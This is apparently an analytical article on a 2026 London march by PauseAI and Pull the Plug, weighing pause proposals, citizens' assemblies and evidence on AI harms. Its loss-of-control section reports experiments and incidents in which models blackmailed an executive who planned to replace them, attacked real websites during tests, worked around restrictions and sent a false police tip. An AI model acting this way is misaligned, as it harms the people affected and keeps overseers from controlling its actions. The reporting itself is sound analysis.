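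Belrose argues in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a pause could make AI more dangerous. Safety researchers would have only older models to study. Chips would keep improving, so AI might leap ahead when the pause ended and give immense power to whoever controlled the first few systems. PauseAI would address these concerns by allowing some approved training runs for research and pausing chip development too. Both measures would give the agency more to do. PauseAI UK's plan would also give the agency control of any superhuman AI before its release, and the agency could use that AI to enforce the treaty. Giving the agency this much control is in tension with PauseAI's warning about a single point of failure.

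The benefits lost to a pause are harder to judge, because nobody knows what the unbuilt models would have done. PauseAI points out that almost all existing AI would stay legal, including narrow systems such as those that help diagnose cancer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter of a pause suggests that America and China prepare the means to pause now, and agree on a red line that would trigger the pause and on what they would need to see before starting again. That would delay the loss of benefits, but it relies on both countries recognising the red line before they cross it.

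Some critics worry more about the compromise that politicians would actually pass. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, which disputes this view, summarises it as a fear that a "second best" pause would bind only one country and be worse than nothing. PauseAI also says that a national pause, or an international one without proper enforcement, might be worse than no pause, and hopes to avoid this by being clear about what it wants.

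### Citizens' assemblies

Pull the Plug calls for "binding" citizens' assemblies on its website. Making them binding is the ambitious part of the demand, because governments often ask the public for advice and then ignore it.

Organisers of such an assembly usually send invitations to thousands of random addresses. From the people who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and so on. The members spend several weekends hearing from experts and campaigners, discuss what they heard in small groups, and vote on recommendations. Payment helps people who couldn't otherwise spare the time. The method can't remove every bias, since some people always decline, but it prevents the keenest campaigners from taking most of the places.

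The best-known precedent for Pull the Plug's model is the Citizens' Assembly that Ireland set up in 2016, with 99 randomly chosen members and a judge in the chair. After five weekends on abortion, the members voted to replace the near-total ban in the constitution, and 64% favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66% of voters supported repeal. Abortion on request, up to twelve weeks, became legal the following January. Future Humanism, a commentary site, says Ireland used the same model to break its deadlock over both abortion and same-sex marriage, but same-sex marriage came out of an earlier convention in which a third of the members were politicians.

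Neither body had binding powers. The Irish assembly's advice became law because politicians took it up and voters agreed. A British assembly would face a further obstacle, because Parliament can always overrule or repeal an earlier decision. In practice, "binding" would probably mean a public promise by ministers to carry out whatever the assembly decided. Transformer notes that campaigns on climate and economics have made similar demands and rarely got far. There was also little sign of public demand for an assembly on AI. A petition for one, Mizzen (2025), *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, closed after six months with 85 signatures, though small petitions often fail because few people hear about them.

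One critic thought binding assemblies would be a disaster because much of the public is badly informed about vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Another person replied that assembly members, unlike most people answering a poll, hear detailed evidence and have time to consider it. That is a good reply as long as the evidence is balanced, but whoever runs an assembly has a lot of influence because they choose the experts and the question. If Pull the Plug ended up running its own assembly, it would have to convince sceptics that a campaign group had chosen both fairly.

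The discussion in the Bloomsbury church was easier to criticise. One marcher called it "pretty silly" to draw an assembly from protesters. Someone answered that the discussion had other uses, because people remember more of what they discuss, make friends and come back, and get used to the idea of assemblies. Those are sensible reasons to hold such a meeting at the end of a march, but they don't give a government reason to act on its conclusions.

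### Where the two demands could conflict

The demands are quite compatible in principle. PauseAI wants frontier AI under "democratic control" before development resumes, but says little about how ordinary people would exercise that control, and an assembly is one possible way. PauseAI's treaty proposal also recommends a ban on training AI with copyrighted material, which would slow the companies down and please the illustrators on the march.

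PauseAI already wants an assembly to back a pause. If the members heard the evidence and voted against one, perhaps because they hoped for new medicines, Pull the Plug would have to accept the result or abandon its main principle. PauseAI could respect the vote and keep campaigning, but it could hardly ask ministers to carry out the decision.

There is some reason to think an assembly would be cautious. Real Media's *Pull The Plug* cites a representative British survey in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and benefit to society ahead of economic gains, speed or international competition. But respondents didn't have to give anything up, and assembly members would spend whole weekends hearing about the drawbacks of caution.

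A vote in favour could also be awkward, because members might tell Britain to halt frontier development immediately, whatever other countries did. This would be a significant step, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the company could move the work to California. Britain would then have the sort of national pause that PauseAI fears could backfire.

Miller wrote that he had kept PauseAI UK's sign-up page and demands separate from the other campaign so that its message stayed "clearly focused on the risks of future AI".

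## What harms brought people to the march, and how strong is the evidence for them?

The strength of the evidence for the marchers' fears varies a lot. Nobody seriously disputes that people use AI to make sexual images of women and children, but economists still disagree about AI's effect on jobs. Extinction can't be observed before it happens, so anyone worried about it has to rely on arguments, expert opinion and the way current models behave.

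### Loss of control and extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, met PauseAI in the week of the march. PauseAI quoted him in its press release as saying that if companies build a superintelligence, most experts put the chance of human extinction "somewhere between 10 and 50 percent".

The largest survey of researchers doesn't quite support him. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, so at most about half were in Russell's range or above it. The median answer was 5% for two versions of the question and 10% for a third. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and worried researchers may have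 been more likely to do so.

However, Russell assumed that the companies succeed, while survey respondents had to allow for the chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Someone who sees a 50% chance of superintelligence, and a 5% chance overall that it kills everyone, thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction if it arrives. Adjusting for this brings the survey's figures closer to Russell's. But the survey's questions also covered permanent and severe loss of human power, which people could survive, so its figures for extinction alone would be lower.

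Other groups have given much lower estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. Superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting nearer events, put it at 0.38%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' estimates.

It is also unclear how much expertise in building AI helps with this question. In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain power and avoid being switched off. That argument is central to PauseAI's case. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Joseph Miller's claim of a "scientific consensus" that superintelligence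 could be catastrophic is fair if "could" only means that experts take the possibility seriously, but there is no consensus on how likely it is.

Other evidence comes from experiments. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one test, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the figure doesn't show how often this would happen in an ordinary office. But nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone or to protect themselves.

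In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its models had also broken into real systems during security tests, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported in July. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

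The models had good reason to think that nothing was real, so they could simply have misunderstood. To test this, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely, then attacked anyway. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but "within a narrow scope". The models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never hidden what they did or coordinated with other agents.

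In October, Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip went to spam, but the police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Anthropic said the impact was minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

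In all of these cases, Claude was trying to finish its work rather than seize power, roughly like the AI at the start of the paperclip story. The incidents support the safety camp's claims that models sometimes try to get around limits and that their makers don't always notice in time. They don't show that a model could do something its makers couldn't undo, or that better training won't fix the problem first.

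### Autonomous weapons

The student who spoke outside Meta was partly right about the Pentagon's winged robots. Two prototypes of an uncrewed American fighter aircraft first flew in 2025. The US Air Force says people will decide when such aircraft use their weapons. American policy is looser. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

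Armies want more autonomy partly because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves over the last part of the flight after a pilot has picked the target. Bondar (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that this raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An army at war is unlikely to give up gains that large unilaterally. Once a drone can finish an attack without its pilot, letting it choose the target is a fairly small technical step.

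The most serious known case of 2026 involved AI that helped people choose targets to strike. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. Staff may have checked many of the targets beforehand, and different teams could work at the same time, so the rate doesn't prove that nobody checked carefully.

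One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

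If the officials are right, requiring a human decision offers less protection than it seems to. Someone who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may barely check each one. The speakers at King's Cross mostly warned about weapons that kill without human involvement. But hurried approval is already a danger, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't prevent it.

### Jobs

Evans's best argument is about jobs. He remembers experts in the 1970s predicting that the silicon chip would leave virtually everyone in Britain idle by 1999. They were wrong, and he concludes that "new technology creates more work than it destroys".

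So far, total employment supports him. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

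European evidence is similar. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms which adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 later employed more people. However, its data end before ChatGPT's release, and a growing firm may be taking customers from its rivals. In May, Banque de France (2026) reported on a survey of euro-area firms. Manufacturing and service firms that used AI more heavily tended to expect their workforces to grow faster, but construction and trade firms showed no clear pattern.

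Young Americans have done much worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. It is also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing the simple work that firms used to give to beginners. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap. The two groups of occupations were already diverging in some ways before ChatGPT. The gap narrows when the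 researchers allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms.

The French figures are similar for hiring but less gloomy overall. In October, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported on a study by France's central bank and the business school HEC Paris, which found that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen since November 2022 by 28% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The exposed occupations were hiring about 75,000 fewer young people a year. But departures from permanent jobs had also fallen, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. Young people who already had jobs were keeping them longer, which left fewer openings for those still looking. Banque de France's *Generative AI* adds that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ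 significantly from that at other firms.

Canadian researchers have found less sign of an effect. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, used Statistics Canada's household survey up to December 2025. Employment had grown by about 5% among workers aged 15 to 29 and by 10% among those aged 30 to 49. Within each group, growth did not differ significantly between jobs that AI might replace and other jobs. The younger group is much wider than the American one and includes teenagers who work in shops and cafés, so it could hide a problem among recent graduates. For example, the number of coders under 30 had stagnated. A newer Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI was to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense (*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The Bank of Canada,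 however, found that unemployed people had been having more trouble getting into jobs highly exposed to AI.

Remote work might explain some of this. Beginners are harder to train when nobody is in the office, and most jobs that people can do from home involve the kind of desk work that AI can do. Lambert and Schindler tried to separate the two explanations using 243 million hires in four English-speaking countries. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, the effect of AI largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for remote work, partly with Lambert and Schindler's data, and still found a gap. Their records run to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's study stops in 2025. It is hard to say who is right. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, notes that other researchers have found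 similar falls in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

Employers' announcements don't settle the question either. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* mentions 5,000 job cuts at Barclays and buyouts that Microsoft offered to 60,000 employees. Companies cut jobs for many reasons, and the French Treasury, DG Trésor, warns that some cite AI to hide their real reasons.

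Evans is therefore right about total employment so far, but that doesn't help a graduate who can't find a first job. His historical comparison also has a weakness. In the past, people who lost work to machines could move to work that machines couldn't do. If AI comes to do nearly all mental work as well as people can, it could do most of the new jobs too. Evans replies that people will always want to deal with people, and gives the example of television viewers, who like to hear the weather forecast from a friendly face. That is probably true of weather presenters and nurses, but few people care whether a person or a machine does their company's accounts.

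### Creative work

The picture-book illustrators had two separate complaints, one about copying and one about lost work.

The first harm is mostly a matter of record. AI companies have trained models on huge quantities of copyrighted text and pictures, and usually argue that this was legal. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, an American judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The phrase "the theft of copyright" in Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* therefore goes further than the courts have, at least for books that a company bought.

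British illustrators may have no remedy under British copyright law if a company trains a model on their work abroad and then offers it to British customers. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that Stability's image generator was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store Getty's pictures.

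British law lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only if they are doing non-commercial research. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting AI companies train on any work unless its owner had opted out. Artists objected that they would have to police thousands of websites, many run by other people. Of those who answered the consultation online, 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's plan. In March 2026, less than three weeks after the march, ministers told Parliament that they no longer had a preferred option. That left the old law in place and didn't solve the problem of companies training AI abroad.

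There is less evidence about lost work, but it mostly supports the illustrators. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found that advertisements for making images on a large freelancing website fell by 17% compared with those for manual work after image generators appeared. The Society of Authors surveyed its members in early 2024, and about 800 answered. Of the illustrators, 26% said they had already lost work to AI, though those who had were probably more likely to reply. Mehdi, Lesica and colleagues (2026) found slower job growth in some Canadian cultural industries since late 2022, but couldn't tell whether AI was responsible.

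Freelance work probably declines first, because clients can stop commissioning it without dismissing anyone. The loss can therefore easily go unrecorded in official employment figures. The illustrators' deeper fear, that creativity itself will suffer, is much harder to test.

### Deepfakes, slop and dependence on AI

In its statement on the day, Pull the Plug accused politicians of giving AI the power to "hurt children". Sexual deepfakes are the clearest example. A user can upload an ordinary photo and ask for a version without clothes, which takes seconds and no skill.

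In January 2026 users of X were using public replies to ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a sample of 20,000 images and scaled up to estimate that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its definition included people in swimwear or underwear, so many of the images would not have been illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse material and has it removed, uses a stricter test. It found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Better searching may explain some of the increase, but surely not most of it.

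Britain responded quickly by the standards of AI law. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January, and a new offence of creating intimate images came into force in February. Ministers also promised to ban tools made for undressing people in photos. But the offence applies to the person who makes the image, who may be anonymous or abroad. The police can prosecute someone they can identify, such as a classmate or a former partner. The harm is well documented, and the remaining doubt is whether the law can be enforced.

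Slop, the mass-produced AI-generated text, music and video that fills websites, annoyed many people but didn't frighten them. The marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 web articles through an AI detector in 2025 and estimated that about half of new articles were machine-written, though it found that few of the machine-written ones appeared in Google's results. The music service Deezer reported that AI tracks made up 34% of its daily uploads in November 2025, but only about 0.5% of listening. Most slop seems to have almost no audience. These figures are rough because detectors make mistakes.

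Rachael Kent complained outside Meta about which material platforms choose to promote, and there is some decent evidence for her complaint. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared what about 800 Twitter users saw with what they would have seen in date order. Twitter's algorithm showed them more angry posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it chose. The study didn't test her claim about vaccines or "bio-hacking".

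Some marchers told Transformer that relying on AI might harm people's ability to think. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this on nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish school. Pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better at the exercises than those who practised without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one could use it. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. The marchers' worry seems justified for people who let AI do the work while they are supposed to be learning. There is much less evidence about adults who already know how to do the work themselves.

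### Facial recognition

Live facial recognition is the most visible form in Britain of the surveillance that the Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer feared. A police camera films people in the street, and software compares every face with a watchlist. If it finds a likely match, an officer decides whether to stop the person.

The Metropolitan Police says its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. These scans led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000 faces. Critics who call the live system hopelessly inaccurate are therefore out of date. Eight of the ten people it wrongly picked out were black, which is worrying, although ten cases are too few to measure bias precisely.

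The evidence of bias is stronger for a different system, which police use to compare a suspect's picture with photos they already hold. The National Physical Laboratory tested the system's software and reported in December 2025 that, at one setting, searches produced false matches for 5.5% of black people, 4% of Asian people and 0.04% of white people. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in testing.

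The main objection to police facial recognition is that it scans millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. Better software wouldn't change that, and could make the problem worse, since an accurate system is more useful to a government that wants to follow its critics. No British law deals specifically with police facial recognition, so officers rely on their general powers, along with data protection, equality and human rights law. Campaigners could reasonably complain that ministers were expanding the system before deciding on its rules. The government consulted on a legal framework in the winter before the march, but in January, before it had the answers, it announced an increase from 10 camera vans to 50.

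### Data centres

Environmental claims drew some of the loudest reactions on the march. Evans heard a speaker predict that AI would exhaust the Earth's resources, and compared the booing crowd to cavemen howling at an eclipse. The speaker's prediction can be checked, at least roughly.

A large data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, about as much as 324,000 typical British homes using 2,700 kilowatt-hours each. Its water use depends on how it cools its computers. Evaporative cooling, at a commonly used average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, would need about 1.6 billion litres a year, as much as 31,000 people use at home, while a sealed system that recirculates the same water needs hardly any.

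One person's share of AI's electricity and water use is tiny. Google (2025) estimated that a typical text question to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. The table assumes 50 such questions a day.

| Use over one year | Electricity | Water for cooling |
|---|---|---|
| One person asking 50 questions a day | 4.4 kWh | 4.7 litres |
| One home, for all purposes | 2,700 kWh | – |
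| One 100-megawatt data centre | 876 million kWh | From almost none to 1.6 billion litres |

Giving up AI would therefore save a person electricity equal to less than 0.2% of their home's use. Google's figure excludes training the model and the water used by power stations. Making a video or running an agent for hours also takes far more power than answering a question. Even so, critics are right that an ordinary user has no reason to feel guilty.

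Marchers who worried about a particular site had a better case. A data centre takes all its electricity and water from one place, and low average use nationally doesn't help a water company that runs short in a dry summer. But many British sites use little water. In 2025 the trade body techUK and the Environment Agency published a survey of 73 data centres in England. About half used cooling systems that need no water, and 64% used less than 10 million litres a year, which is under a hundredth of the amount in the evaporative example above, though many of the sites were smaller. The industry supplied the numbers, so outside checks would be useful.

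The climate effect depends on how much developers build. With Britain's 2024 electricity mix, the example site would cause about 110,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.03% of national emissions. The government wants at least 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030, equal to 60 such sites, which would add nearly 2%. If developers built all 50 gigawatts in Ofgem's queue, which is very unlikely, they would add about 15%. That figure would fall as the grid got cleaner. More nuclear power, which the crowd booed, would also reduce it.

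The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected this to more than double by 2030. The 2024 figure is more than Britain uses, so Huck is right that data centres use as much as some countries. But it covers everything people do online, including video streaming and banking, not only AI. The phrase "exhausting the Earth's resources" is a wild exaggeration. It would have been fair to say that demand for power is growing fast, with serious effects in some places.

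One marcher also warned about infrasound, which is sound too low for most people to hear. This claim is poorly supported. The best evidence on it comes from research on wind turbines, which have attracted the same complaint. Marshall and colleagues (2023) exposed 37 noise-sensitive adults to simulated turbine infrasound for 72 hours at a time, without telling them when it was on, and found no effect on their sleep or health. That doesn't rule out harm from years of exposure to a different source, but nobody has good evidence of any. The fans and backup generators at data centres do make noise that people can hear, and neighbours it keeps awake have a much stronger complaint.

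## How well did the different groups get along?

The two main groups worked together smoothly on the day, and nobody who wrote about the march described a row between them. Before the march, Miller had called Pull the Plug's organisers "very sincere and good to work with" in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes*. Afterwards, some marchers in each camp complained online about what they had heard from the other.

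### The case for marching together

Maxime Fournes argued outside Google DeepMind that people with very different concerns had all decided AI should slow down. Frieda Lurken told Transformer that the two sides had to come together to make an impact. She described the catastrophes that PauseAI fears as "less likely but very serious". Ethics campaigners who think extinction is unlikely can still march with people who expect it, as long as both want to restrain the same companies.

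Pull the Plug had already borrowed a concern from the safety camp. In February, its home page was mostly about lost jobs, discrimination, and teenagers who turn to chatbots for mental health support, but it also mentioned experts' fear of what would happen if "AI goes rogue" once essential infrastructure depends on it.

PauseAI had another reason to join in, which its partners might have found less flattering. Miller's strategy paper, *One year of PauseAI UK*, argues that job losses and killer robots will move many people more than the risk of extinction does, because they are easier to picture. It calls these concerns important in themselves, but also "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction". An illustrator who has lost commissions to AI might start to wonder what happens when AI can do everybody's job, and then who would be in charge. Or she might be satisfied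 with a licence fee and stop campaigning. The paper offers no evidence about how often people go from such concerns to worrying about extinction.

In a later appeal for funds, PauseAI's leaders wrote that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the people's assembly. The marcher from the evenly split table remembered extinction being only one item on a long list in the final summary, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Some people may well have come to support a pause, but the assembly didn't hold a vote.

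### Complaints from the safety camp

That marcher, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, described his first protest in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), published on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the AI safety camp write. He wants companies to stop making language models smarter, but apart from the risk of extinction he is optimistic about AI. He takes deepfakes and job losses seriously and thinks the worry about water is silly. He was therefore bound to disagree with quite a few of the complaints about AI made during the long afternoon.

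He found most of the speeches "frankly dumb" and the mood that of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", adding in a footnote that he minded "generic" most. One speaker, almost certainly Rachael Kent, had attacked monopolies and companies' duty to their shareholders. He objected that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a monopoly or traded on the stock market. This was a bit unfair, because Kent was speaking outside Meta. Meta and Google were both listed companies that the American government had sued as monopolists. But he was right that her speech had little to do with a pause.

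He liked the chant "Pause AI! 'Cause we don't wanna die!" but kept quiet during "Pull the plug!" because he didn't want to advertise the group of that name. He wasn't worried about slop. He was angriest about "Techbros, back in the basement!" People in PauseAI UK's group chat later argued at length about the word "techbro", and one person who followed the argument thought the side that wanted to drop the word had won. That side had a good case. PauseAI has little to gain from insulting people who work at AI companies, since it wants them to blow the whistle and its own chief executive came from the industry.

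The marcher still felt broadly positive about PauseAI and said he might go to another of its protests, but probably not one held jointly with a group he disliked. He accepted that allies can cooperate despite deep disagreements, but he didn't feel the other side was cooperating with him. He guessed that Pull the Plug and the smaller partners had chosen most of the speakers. This is consistent with Transformer's report that PauseAI's leaders talked about existential risk while other speakers covered other subjects.

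In the replies on LessWrong, one commenter thought protest was a left-wing medium, so the people who are good at it will bring left-wing views along. The commenter recalled that the most talented speaker by far at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in March 2024 had condemned AI companies for violence against Palestine. Others pointed out that the right holds protests too.

A vegetarian made a better point, that a campaign can lose its focus even when everybody on the march has the same politics. The example was an imaginary campaign to close mink farms because they might spread swine flu. If it became a general protest against factory farming, the vegetarian would expect the same sort of trouble, despite agreeing that factory farming is bad.

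A full-time PauseAI volunteer who had given up a job in AI research and development gave the most direct defence of the coalition. The volunteer said the march was for the public, journalists and politicians, not for LessWrong's readers, and that sharing it had brought more people out. "Dilution cost was low," the volunteer concluded. This is a committed supporter's judgement, not based on any measurement. Another marcher had expected to feel conflicted but came away trusting Miller and Matilda da Rui more. But the main harm from dilution would be people deciding not to come next time, and nobody has counted how many did.

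Miller had anticipated the disagreement, writing before the march that most people in AI safety favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings about working with actual groups that don't emphasise extinction. One critic replied that the value of a broad coalition depends on what is holding a campaign back. If a good policy were within reach and only needed more support, recruiting anyone who backed it would make sense. But the critic argued that the policies that would help are drastic, such as a treaty with China or a ban on private individuals owning more than eight AI chips, and that politicians won't consider them unless they understand what superintelligence would be. In the critic's experience, even people at AI companies tend to picture a much more competent chatbot rather than something that could outmanoeuvre its opponents, and talk about present harms mostly distracts from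 explaining the difference.

That argument is strong for briefing a minister but weaker for a march, because a placard has room for about eight words and a crowd can't explain superintelligence properly. A march can show that people care, and a few hundred people with mixed motives do that better than half as many who agree with each other.

### The hype objection

The blogger sayyesdono, who was on the march, had almost the opposite complaint, having heard "a lot of AI hype from speakers and organisers". The blogger called warnings about artificial general intelligence "the worst possible popular front", meaning the worst basis for an alliance against the companies.

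The blogger regards "AI" as a marketing term for many different technologies, a lot of them used badly. In the blogger's view, people who warn that AI might soon outwit humanity are agreeing with the companies that their product is extraordinarily powerful. A minister who believes the warning might decide that Britain needs more AI, and quickly. The blogger also sees talk of doom as far removed from where most people come across AI, such as at work or when they apply for a job. And sayyesdono was more radical than Pull the Plug, thinking it futile to hope that companies would embrace regulation when the economic system rewards them for behaving as they do.

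Campaigners do repeat the companies' warnings. In its press release on the day, PauseAI pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed a statement about the severe risk from AI. But a warning that suits a company can still be true. PauseAI also wanted governments to stop these companies from building their next product, which would not help them sell it. The break-ins by Anthropic's models, which came to light later in 2026, are evidence of real capability that doesn't depend on anybody's advertising.

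Hoes and Gilardi tested whether fear of extinction crowds out concern about AI's other harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in any case. This is encouraging for the coalition, since its two messages needn't compete for the public's sympathy. Ministers have limited time for AI, though, and might still neglect one danger while they deal with the other, which the experiments didn't test.

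After the same march, sayyesdono complained about superintelligence and the LessWrong author complained about big tech. They may have stood near different speakers, but each probably also noticed most what he or she disagreed with. If so, both messages were being heard. The blogger ended hopefully, suspecting that the speakers didn't represent the crowd and seeing promise in how mixed it was.

### How many people came for each group?

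Miller's strategy paper says PauseAI and Pull the Plug were "represented in equal numbers". That contradicts the marcher who guessed that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one of PauseAI's. The marcher based that guess on sign-ups on Luma, the events website where PauseAI hosted its page. But Miller, who was in a much better position to know, wrote in answer to questions about *One year of PauseAI UK* that PauseAI had received more sign-ups than Pull the Plug.

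The marcher didn't explain the calculation. He may have seen 92 sign-ups on PauseAI's page some weeks before the march, then about 300 people in the street, and counted the rest as outsiders. That would give more than two outsiders for every PauseAI supporter. But PauseAI's page eventually reached 227 sign-ups, and Pull the Plug was collecting its own elsewhere.

He also said his guess fitted what he saw, but appearances could easily mislead him. His partner's mother, who had been involved with Extinction Rebellion for some time, spoke of a "rent-a-mob crowd", which he took to mean people who turn up to every left-wing protest. She had been to PauseAI protests before, so a marcher who looked like a veteran of climate protests, and might be assumed to support Pull the Plug, could have come for either group or both.

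Sign-up counts also overstate attendance. According to a commenter who questioned Miller's figures, more than 100 people signed up for PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind in June 2025 and about 75 came. At the same rate, 227 sign-ups would mean about 170 marchers. That seems plausible, since Miller estimated that the group had perhaps 100 volunteers who would fairly reliably come when asked, and they could bring friends.

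The same commenter took "equal numbers" literally, halved the crowd of 300 and concluded that only about 150 people had marched for a pause. Miller thought this was a bit low because many people were there for both groups. That overlap can change the count a lot. Suppose 100 people came only for PauseAI, 100 only for Pull the Plug and 100 for both. Each group could then truthfully claim 200 of the 300 marchers, while a critic could also be right that only a third had come for PauseAI alone.

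Such overlaps are normal at big protests. Fisher, Dow and Ray (2017), in *Intersectionality takes it to the streets*, surveyed people at the Women's March in Washington and found that many had come for several causes at once. Nobody did a similar survey at King's Cross. The best guess is a roughly even split between PauseAI and its partners, with PauseAI having somewhat more sign-ups and placards and its partners apparently having more speakers.

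### Two names for one march

PauseAI changed the title of its event page before the march. An apparently earlier version, with 24 sign-ups, is titled "PauseAI x Pull the Plug: March Against the Machines". By 5 February, when 92 people had signed up, the title was "AI Safety March", although the old name remained at the top of the description. Sign-ups normally rise, and the version with 92 also linked to both groups' websites, so PauseAI almost certainly dropped the shared name rather than adopting it late. Pull the Plug kept using it.

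PauseAI doesn't seem to have given a reason for the change. It fits Miller's wish to keep the two brands "clearly distinct", and it happened at least three weeks before the march, so it can't have been a reaction to the speeches. But "AI safety" is the name of one of the two camps, and an illustrator who would happily march against the machines because she was angry about copying might not have thought an AI safety march had anything to do with her.

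The strategy paper explains why the brand matters so much to PauseAI UK. It predicts that concern about advanced AI will grow as the technology improves, and says newly worried people should find PauseAI when they search online. A group known for complaining about everything to do with AI would lose that advantage. The paper also says campaigners are often tempted to weaken their demands for a quick gain. PauseAI's name is meant to protect against this, since nobody can introduce the group without mentioning the pause.

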